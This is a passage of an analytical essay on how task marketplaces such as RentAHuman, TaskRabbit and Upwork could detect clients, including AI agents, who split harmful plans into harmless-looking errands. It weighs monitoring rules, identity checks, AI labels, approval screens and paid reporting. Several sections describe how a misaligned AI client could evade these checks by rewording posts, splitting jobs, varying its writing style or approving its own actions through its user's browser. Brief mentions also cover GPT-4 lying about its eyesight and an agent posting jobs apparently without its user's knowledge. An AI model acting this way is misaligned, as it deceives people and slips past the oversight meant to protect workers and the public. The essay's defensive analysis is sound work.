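The American drivers had to work out for themselves whom to tell, but anyone in Ukraine can report a suspicious job offer to a Telegram chatbot run by the SBU, the security service behind Operation Spiderweb. Ukraine offers this channel because Russian intelligence services recruit people there online for arson, bombings and spying. The chatbot had received more than 5,000 reports by April 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025), and more than 18,000 by February 2026, according to LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026).

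In *The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor*, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) asks people to report any stranger who offers easy money or wants them to deliver an unknown parcel, photograph a building or buy certain materials from a construction store. Krook and JURIST use the same harmless-looking errands as examples of task splitting. Someone who knows the list can report such a request without working out what the job is for or seeing any other part of the plan.

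SBU and police officers also visit schools and hand out cards with personal phone numbers. A few days after one such visit in the Ternopil region, a student told a juvenile police officer that somebody had tried to recruit her. Her report prevented a crime and identified the handler, an SBU adviser told LB.ua.

Others took the work. The Irish Times' *How Russia recruits Ukrainians to attack their own country* (2025) says that by December 2025 the SBU had arrested more than 800 people in two years for crimes on Russian orders, and that over a quarter of those arrested since 2024 were minors. Many of the people arrested said they hadn't known who the client was. Comparing reports with arrests gives over 20 reports for every arrest, but the comparison is rough, because some reports must be duplicates or mistakes, some recruits escaped arrest, and the SBU has an interest in presenting its campaign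 as a success. If reports did outnumber acceptances by 20 to one, the earlier formula would give a client less than a 5% chance of hiring anyone before being reported.

The attacks increased anyway. According to Euromaidan Press (2026), Ukrainian recruits carried out or prepared nine terrorist attacks for Russia in 2024 and 61 in 2025, 27 of which police stopped during preparation. A large intelligence service may lose only one handler's account from a report that the formula counts as final.

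Recruiters have also attacked the reporting channel. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU warns*, the agency uncovered dozens of attempts in 2026 in which Russian operatives posed as its officers. When officers detained one retired soldier, he could not believe that he had not been working for his country. UNN's *"Burn the FSB agent" effectively* warns of fake copies of the reporting chatbot on Telegram. A reporting channel helps only if the client doesn't control who answers. The Russian lorry driver who found drones in his cargo called his boss.

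### The conditions that helped

Five conditions recur in these cases, though few of the intermediaries had all five: knowing what pattern to look for, seeing the victim or the object, having time to ask questions, having someone to call, and losing nothing by refusing.

| | Known pattern | Sight of victim or object | Time to ask | Someone to call | No loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
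| UK branch staff | Yes, from training | Victim | Some, despite the queue | Police | Yes |
| Stephanie Reyes, UPS Store | Unclear | Victim and sealed parcel | A day | Sheriff's office | Probably |
| Lori Kimbler, Lyft | No | Victim and cash | The drive | Police, after Lyft failed | Unclear |
| Florida driver, 2025 | Unclear | Victim and taped box | The drive | Sheriff's office | No, a $700 job |
| Student in Ternopil | Yes, from a talk | Neither | Yes | A police officer | Only the money on offer |
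| One-off worker hired by message | Rarely | Sometimes the object | Until the deadline | Police, perhaps the platform | No, the pay is in escrow |

Some of these conditions can substitute for others. The student recognised the kind of offer, though she saw neither a victim nor a parcel. Kimbler apparently didn't know about the scam, but she met a frightened old man surrounded by cash. Everyone in the table had somebody to call. This is partly a selection effect, because a worker who had doubts and told nobody would not appear in the news.

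Seeing the victim did the most to alert the drivers, and it is the advantage a one-off worker is least likely to have. A courier scam forces the fraudster to send a stranger to the victim's door. A client planning something else can have one worker leave a package at a locker and another collect it, so that neither meets anyone who could contradict the cover story. Workers on the same plan could in principle compare what they know, as Kimbler and the old man did, but the client has no reason to introduce them.

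### Whether gig workers could do what bank staff do

These figures are a poor guide to a gig marketplace because bank clerks work under different conditions. A clerk has a steady wage, colleagues nearby and an employer that wants suspicious payments stopped. Clerks also handle ordinary transactions all day, so an unusual one stands out, whereas a gig worker on a first errand has nothing to compare it with.

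Some of these advantages can be extended to gig workers. Thomas had learned about fraud while working for the police and used that knowledge on a $20 Uber fare. The school talks in Ukraine reached people who had no job. Newsday reports that German authorities have publicly warned about Russian recruitment through social media. Three years before Kimbler's trip, the FBI had warned about scammers' use of rideshare drivers, but a warning does little for drivers who never see it. Kimbler wanted Lyft to email all its drivers about the scam and explain what to do.

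Information alone is not enough, as the shops with warning signs show. AARP recommends combining training with a policy that lets employees refuse a suspicious sale, so that a cashier doesn't have to risk their job to protect a stranger's savings. The equivalent for a gig worker would be keeping all or part of the fee after stopping a job to report it. Kimbler did the right thing and was afraid to drive afterward, although she needed the money for rent.

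Training also works best against crimes that have happened many times. A misaligned AI might come up with a new plan that no leaflet describes. A broad list like the SBU's could still cover it, but outside a war it would cause many false alarms, because collecting parcels and photographing buildings are ordinary jobs on RentAHuman.

Teaching workers how dishonest clients behave may be more practical than giving them a list of suspicious errands. The clues in these cases included a fee far above the going rate, a demand for secrecy, a request to waive the signature requirement and a client who called whenever the car stopped. Any of these could just as easily appear in a new kind of plan. But a careful AI client could offer the normal rate, keep the signature requirement and not call.

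## What monitoring of task marketplaces could add

A client can remove every clue that a worker might notice and still leave evidence in the marketplace's records. The worker who collects a parcel sees one address and one label, but the company running the site can see that the same account rented a storage unit on Monday and hired a van driver on Wednesday, that one card paid for everything, and that all three workers went to the same street. TaskRabbit says it collects the task, time, date and location of bookings, as well as the messages users send each other.

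A site that holds these records doesn't necessarily review them. TaskRabbit's (2024) terms of service allow the company to review what users post but don't require it to. Software could scan every job cheaply, but that helps only if it catches harmful jobs without blocking too many legitimate ones.

### Seven rules tested on 303 posts

Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple monitoring rules on the 303 RentAHuman posts they had already sorted by hand. The rules used keyword searches and numerical thresholds.

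| What the rule looks for | Posts flagged | Counted as abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts | 8 | 8 |
| Shared passwords | 4 | 4 |
| Payment or contact outside the site | 18 | 18 |
| Help with login codes | 1 | 1 |
| Secrecy or impersonation | 2 | 2 |
| Many places at a low price | 35 | 34 |
| Following social media accounts | 5 | 5 |
| Any of the seven | 52 | 51 |

Some posts triggered several rules, so the rows add up to more than 52. Only one alarm was false, and the researchers conclude that basic screening is feasible.

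The test overstates how well the rules work, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labelling the posts and so knew which posts they wanted to catch when they chose the keywords. They argue that this order prevented circularity, but it only kept the rules from influencing the original labels. A stricter test would base the rules on the first week's posts and apply them to the second week's.

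The rules also slightly influenced the final labels. They flagged two posts that one researcher had considered borderline, and the two researchers then looked again and counted both posts as abuse. If the researchers had decided the other way, there would have been three false alarms instead of one. They also did not count obvious test and spam posts as false alarms, reasoning that a site would want to remove those anyway.

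According to the study, the rules caught every post that the researchers had labelled security-relevant. This is surprising because none of the seven rules obviously applies to one of those posts, from a man who wanted a cold drink at a club door in Barcelona.

The sample is also small. It had one false alarm among 252 harmless posts, a rate of 0.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.2%.

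Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a careful client could evade the rules by rewording a request for new accounts, keeping the conversation on the site, or splitting a job for many workers into several smaller posts. Splitting the job would defeat the rule that caught the most abuse. A language model could make all three changes in seconds. An errand for a single courier might not trigger any of the rules even without these changes.

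### When harmful jobs are rare

The study reports false positives below 2%, meaning that one of the 52 flagged posts was harmless. That share would be higher on a site with less abuse. The researchers counted about one in six RentAHuman posts as abuse, so most posts that looked abusive were. Plans to hurt people are presumably much rarer, so more of the posts flagged for them would be harmless.

Suppose a marketplace handles a million jobs, ten of which are part of a seriously harmful plan. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would find nine of the ten. It would also flag about 10,000 harmless jobs, so only about one in 1,100 flagged jobs would be harmful.

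| Harmful jobs per million | Harmful jobs flagged | Harmless jobs flagged | Real alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.01% | 5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 |
| 170,000 | 90% | 1% | 153,000 | 8,300 |

The last row uses roughly the share of abuse that Mehta and Deshkumar counted, and at that share the same filter is right about 95% of the time. The second row shows a narrower filter, which misses half of the harmful jobs but produces only 20 false alarms for each one it finds. For very rare harms, a site may do better looking for a few unmistakable signs than trying to catch everything.

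Ten thousand false alarms would be manageable, since checking them at five minutes each would take one person about five months. For comparison, Upwork (2026), in its transparency report for 2025, counts 240,800 user reports of suspected violations and gives a median review time of 22 minutes.

The harder problem is that reviewers checking the alarms see the same ordinary-looking errand that the worker saw. If they recognised half of the nine harmful jobs and mistakenly stopped 2% of the harmless ones, they would prevent four or five harmful jobs and block about 200 honest clients.

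Upwork uses filters to block scams, a common problem. It estimates that in 2025 its systems stopped about 553,600 potential scam jobs from going online, roughly one for every four jobs that users did post. Language models check all new job posts against its policies, and they found nearly 40,000 violations that other models and user reports had missed. These are the company's own figures, and nobody outside it can check how many scams got through.

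Scams also give a company plenty of examples it can use to improve its filter, but a marketplace that unknowingly hosts ten dangerous jobs a year has almost no examples of those to learn from. Only about 0.02% of user reports on Upwork, or roughly 50, concerned a risk to public security.

Upwork requires its models for job posts to reach 90% accuracy before they can take minor actions by themselves, such as sending a warning, and 95% before they can permanently block an account. Upwork doesn't define accuracy, but if it means the share of decisions that are correct, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate in the example with ten harmful jobs.

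### Linking jobs that look harmless separately

The best reason for a marketplace to examine clients rather than single posts is that a client can split a plan across several jobs. In JURIST's example, a client who wants to learn somebody's daily routine has three workers observe one place each. Suppose that 1% of ordinary jobs ask someone to observe a particular address. One such job would be no reason for suspicion. But if an honest client's jobs were independent of each other, only one in a million honest clients who posted three jobs would ask for this all three times.

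But an honest client's jobs are usually related. Estate agents, insurers and delivery companies want buildings photographed every day, so a filter that counted such requests would mostly flag those businesses. To recognise the surveillance, the site's operators would have to know that the same person works at the first address, visits the second and sleeps at the third.

A client can also spread the jobs over several accounts, but the site can still connect accounts that share a payment card, device, internet address or delivery address. Similar wording can also help connect them. Mehta and Deshkumar compared the titles of the RentAHuman posts and found 55 groups of near-duplicates. They also traced the requests to phone a library to a single automated system, GroundAssist, which used two access keys.

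AI clients may make wording a less reliable sign of whether accounts are related. An agent can write each post in a different style to hide a connection. Two strangers who use the same model may also get similar job descriptions, which would make their accounts look related when they aren't.

Linking jobs across marketplaces is harder, because TaskRabbit can't see what a client has posted on Upwork. A payment company might notice first. JURIST found that RentAHuman pays through ordinary cards and bank transfers, so a card issuer could see the same customer paying three marketplaces in one afternoon, though it would see only the amounts and not the errands. Some clients also avoid cards, and 13 of the 303 posts in the February data offered payment in cryptocurrency.

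### What banks have learned about split payments

Banks have linked small transactions for decades. An American bank must file a report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, and it must add up smaller deposits that it knows come from the same person. Splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime called structuring, even if the money was legally obtained. Banks must also report patterns that look suspicious.

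The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury, received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and about 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions in the 2023 financial year. Investigators use these reports. The criminal investigation branch of the US tax authority has said that more than 80% of the cases it recommended for prosecution had a main suspect named in one of them.

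Most alerts still do not result in a report to the authorities. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found that 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the typical bank, about 4% of the reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. That percentage probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, and banks have an interest in lighter reporting rules.

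Banks can monitor related transactions more easily than a task marketplace can monitor related tasks, because money can be added up. A computer can total three deposits of $4,000 and compare the $12,000 with a legal limit. Requests for a backpack, a van and a football ticket can't be totaled this way. Software would need some way to identify which plans require all three, and many of those plans are honest.

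American law protects banks that report customers in good faith and lets them share suspicions of money laundering with each other. A marketplace that told a competitor about a client would have no comparable law to rely on. Split purchases are a problem in other industries too. Tests of gene-synthesis firms, which make DNA to order, have found gaps in their screening of split orders.

### What the marketplaces currently require

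| | TaskRabbit | Upwork | RentAHuman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on clients | Clients must give their real name, but the background checks are for workers | Checks of identity and location, and more for high-risk clients | The homepage mentions verification only for workers' profiles |
| Hiring by AI agents | Clients are responsible for whoever books for them | Agents can draft posts and offers, and a person confirms them | Agents can post jobs and choose workers |
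| Review of job posts | Allowed but not obligatory | Language models check all new posts | Apparently none in February 2026 |

The platforms' written bans are broad. TaskRabbit's *Community Standards Policy* forbids tasks that break the law or create an unreasonable risk to others. Upwork prohibits fake followers, referral sign-ups, taking a professional test for somebody else, and investigating an individual to collect their personal data. It also bans anything that breaks another website's terms of service. These rules would cover nearly all of the fraud that Mehta and Deshkumar found on RentAHuman, but not a phone call to a library.

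Upwork's tighter controls are the least relevant to errands, because the platform is meant for remote computer work and doesn't accept most physical labour. A client who needs a parcel collected would go to TaskRabbit or RentAHuman instead.

Upwork (2026) announced an official connection for AI agents in August after noticing agents that tried to log in on behalf of their users. An agent can now use its user's verified account to turn a request into a job post, find suitable freelancers and draft an offer.

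### Identity checks on clients

Checking clients' identities gives the police somebody to look for after a report, and makes it harder for a client to return under a new name. Upwork's terms allow it to check identity, location and account ownership at registration and from time to time afterwards, according to ConductAtlas' *Upwork Terms of Service*. On RentAHuman, by contrast, an agent can open an account with a name and an email address.

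Upwork makes high-risk clients pass extra checks before they can contact freelancers. It reports that offers from malicious clients fell by more than 91% in 2025. However, it introduced several other measures that year, and it can count only the malicious clients it identified.

A determined client can borrow or buy an identity. One of the RentAHuman posts offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform, and hiring people to pass identity checks would also work on a task marketplace. Such checks would not have stopped Operation Spiderweb either, since the lorry drivers' boss ran a real company under his own name.

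Strict checks also harm honest people. The attorney who wrote for JURIST signed up to RentAHuman from Iran and learned during registration that jobs were not available there. The site applied this restriction to everyone in the country, whatever their intentions. Checks on clients could similarly exclude people, particularly those without a passport or bank account that the site recognises.

### Labels that identify an AI client

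Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required AI systems to identify themselves. A company that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Goodwin, stresses that this duty took effect on time, although the EU postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, including some used in employment, to December 2027.

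The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. Providers must design systems that talk to people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the first interaction, unless this is already obvious. That exception would be hard to claim for agents on RentAHuman, because the site labels nearly every client "human".

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the duty broadly for AI agents. An agent must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting, and it must answer truthfully when asked about its nature. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

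Under this interpretation, GPT-4's lie about its eyesight would be a breach if it happened in the EU today. So would Luna's practice of telling job applicants that it was an AI only when they asked. Mona, which runs the café in Stockholm and emails its suppliers, has to meet the standard now.

Knowing the name of the person behind the agent is likely to help a worker more than the AI label, because the worker then has somebody to contact when an honest user's agent has overstepped. On a marketplace designed for agents, so many jobs would also carry the label that workers would soon stop noticing it.

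A criminal who runs a modified model at home can ignore the disclosure duty. A misaligned AI might ignore it too, since the guidelines rely on providers to design and instruct agents to disclose that they are AI. The duty also doesn't cover messages that an AI drafts and a person reviews and sends.

A label added by the marketplace itself would be more reliable. Mehta and Deshkumar propose telling workers whether each post arrived through a web page or a software interface. EU law doesn't require such a label, because the Commission does not count a platform that only passes on other people's content as a user of the AI system. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), Upwork chose to make a label mandatory on every proposal, message or job post that an agent drafts in the test version of its agent connection. The company's August announcement doesn't mention the label.

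Marketplaces might eventually be able to identify AI-written job posts by scanning them for invisible marks. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) sets 2 December 2026 as the date from which older AI systems, too, must mark their output in a form that software can detect. However, rewording a three-sentence post would probably remove the marks.

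### Making clients state a purpose

A marketplace could require every client to explain what a job is for. None of the three in the table appears to do this. A dishonest client would make up an explanation.

A false reason could still be useful, because a worker can compare it with what they find on arrival, much as Lori Kimbler could when she expected "paperwork" and found a table covered with cash. The site can also compare the reasons one client gives for different jobs. If the storage unit is for a house move and the van is for a film shoot, somebody could ask why both are at the same address. A written reason would also give a deceived worker some evidence that they acted in good faith.

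Upwork already penalises clients whose job descriptions turn out to be wrong, a rule it introduced because freelancers were complaining about misleading posts. It warns the client first and blocks the account if the problem continues. A rule against misstating a task's purpose could work the same way.

Asking clients for a reason would intrude on their privacy. People have lawful reasons not to tell a stranger why they want something collected from a clinic, a lawyer's office or a former partner's home. The site could withhold the reason from the worker unless the client agrees to share it, but without that agreement the person at the door would have nothing to compare. A believable reason might also make workers less careful, as the story about wildlife drones did with the Russian lorry driver.

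### Human approval for risky jobs

In Upwork's test version, an agent could search and read freely, but its user had to confirm any message or job post it prepared. For anything that involved a contract or money, users had to log in to Upwork themselves. In August, the company quoted a customer who described a similar arrangement, in which every change needs the user's explicit confirmation.

A confirmation screen is a strong safeguard against agents that overstep. Mehta and Deshkumar describe an account called "Cursor Agent" that posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a programming tool and perhaps without the programmer's knowledge. A confirmation screen would have told the programmer about the jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest building the same check into the software that connects agents to outside services, so that it would apply even on marketplaces that don't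 require it.

Approval does nothing against a user who wants to cause harm, because that user will approve. It is also a weak check on a misaligned agent. The user, like the worker, sees only one errand at a time, and will probably be quick to approve a request from an agent that has bought supplies for weeks without trouble. An agent that controls its user's browser and knows the password might even give the confirmation itself. Upwork has reported agents trying to log in, so this is a practical concern.

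Someone also has to decide which jobs are risky. If the category includes every parcel and every photograph of a building, users will get dozens of approval requests a week for harmless errands and will approve them without reading them. If it includes only weapons and chemicals, it will miss nearly every job in a plan that a client has carefully split up.

### Report buttons and pay for refusing

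Workers on the larger sites can already report a job. Upwork lets people report job posts, messages and profiles, and now tells them whether their report uncovered a violation. TaskRabbit asks users to report safety incidents after calling the emergency services, and its *What is a Prohibited Task, and why is it important?* asks anyone on its delivery service who comes across a prohibited task to contact support.

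Upwork acted on 79,976 of the 240,800 reports it received in 2025, about a third. That rate is far higher than one alarm in 1,100, mainly because most reports concern scams and broken rules, which are common.

A worker's report becomes much more valuable when the site combines it with its own records. In the earlier example, a job flagged by the filter had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being harmful. If workers are 100 times as likely to report a harmful job as a harmless one, a single report would raise that chance to about 1 in 12, and a second report from another worker would raise it to about 9 in 10. This calculation assumes that the filter and the workers responded to different clues. If they all responded to the same odd phrase, the reports would add much less.

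Even if monitoring software can't pick out a dangerous errand from a million jobs, it could act when a worker reports a concern. It could pull up the client's other jobs, pause those that haven't started, and ask the other workers what they saw. Each worker may know only part of the plan, and the site is the only party that could put them in touch.

None of these marketplaces appears to pay people for a justified refusal, and a worker who stops halfway through a job on RentAHuman risks losing the fee. The nearest equivalent is on Upwork, which refunds the tokens freelancers spent applying for a job when it blocks the client for repeatedly advertising work without hiring anyone.

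Paying for refusals would probably be cheap. If workers stopped and reported one job in a thousand and the site paid $25 for each report, the median price on RentAHuman, the payments would total $25,000 per million jobs, or 2.5 cents per job. Some people would invent suspicions to collect the money. The site could limit this by paying only workers whom a client had already accepted, and by checking for workers who report far more often than others doing similar jobs. It would have to pay for reasonable suspicions that turn out to be wrong, since workers can't know in advance whether they are right. TaskRabbit's policy against knowingly false reports allows for such honest mistakes.

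In the earlier formula, even a small rise in the share of refusing workers who report a suspicious job sharply cuts the client's chance of filling it. A fee for justified reports is the only proposal aimed directly at raising that share. It will do little about jobs that arouse no suspicion.

### Warnings between marketplaces

Marketplaces could tell each other which clients they have banned. This would stop a banned client from moving straight to another site, and it might reveal that accounts on several sites belong to the same client.

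Mistakes would spread just as quickly. Upwork received 110,487 appeals against suspensions in 2025 and granted 32,980, about 30% of them. This doesn't mean that 30% of all suspensions were wrong, because most people who thought their suspension was fair presumably never appealed. But with shared warnings, the clients and freelancers who won their appeals might have lost access to every other site before Upwork had looked at their case, which took a median of eight hours.

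Sharing descriptions of suspicious patterns would do less damage than sharing names. A site that discovers a courier scam could tell other sites the cover story, the usual fee and the type of address, and they could warn their workers without banning anyone. Unlike a list of names, the warning would still work after the client opened a new account. But if it leaked, it would show criminals what to change.

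### Jobs that monitoring would miss

Marketplaces can't monitor what clients ask workers to do once the conversation moves off the site. Eighteen of the posts that Mehta and Deshkumar flagged sent workers to outside contact or payment channels such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Snapchat. TaskRabbit requires users to keep all communication about a task on its platform, and Fiverr forbids payment outside its own system. Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global TOS* reports that Upwork strengthened its communication rules from September 2025, and the company's software now checks for attempts to leave the site before the client and worker have signed a contract.

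Other clients never use a task marketplace. Luna found its staff through a job board and its painters through Yelp. The recruits in the Kuala Lumpur attack met their handlers through a taxi driver and in a bar, and Russian handlers look for people on Telegram. If marketplaces became much stricter, some clients would probably leave, as spammers may have done when Mechanical Turk enforced its rules. But an AI client that left would lose the escrow, worker profiles and speed that make marketplaces attractive.

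Closer monitoring also creates records that could cause harm. To link errands, a site has to keep the addresses that workers visited, the photographs they took and the messages they sent. Linking errands across sites requires somebody to combine these records. The combined records would show when thousands of people were away from home and which client had sent which worker to their door. A stalker or an intelligence service would find them more useful than what they could learn by hiring workers one at a time. Deleting the data after a few weeks would reduce this danger, but a patient client could then keep jobs from being linked by waiting a few weeks between them.

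Even perfect marketplace records would not expose some harmful plans. If a client only needs someone to phone a library and ask when it opens, the call is lawful, the payment is ordinary, and there is no second job to link it to. The call is harmful only because of the plan behind it, which the marketplace never receives. If an AI agent wrote the plan, the company that runs the model may have it in its logs, but it won't if the client runs the model on their own computer.
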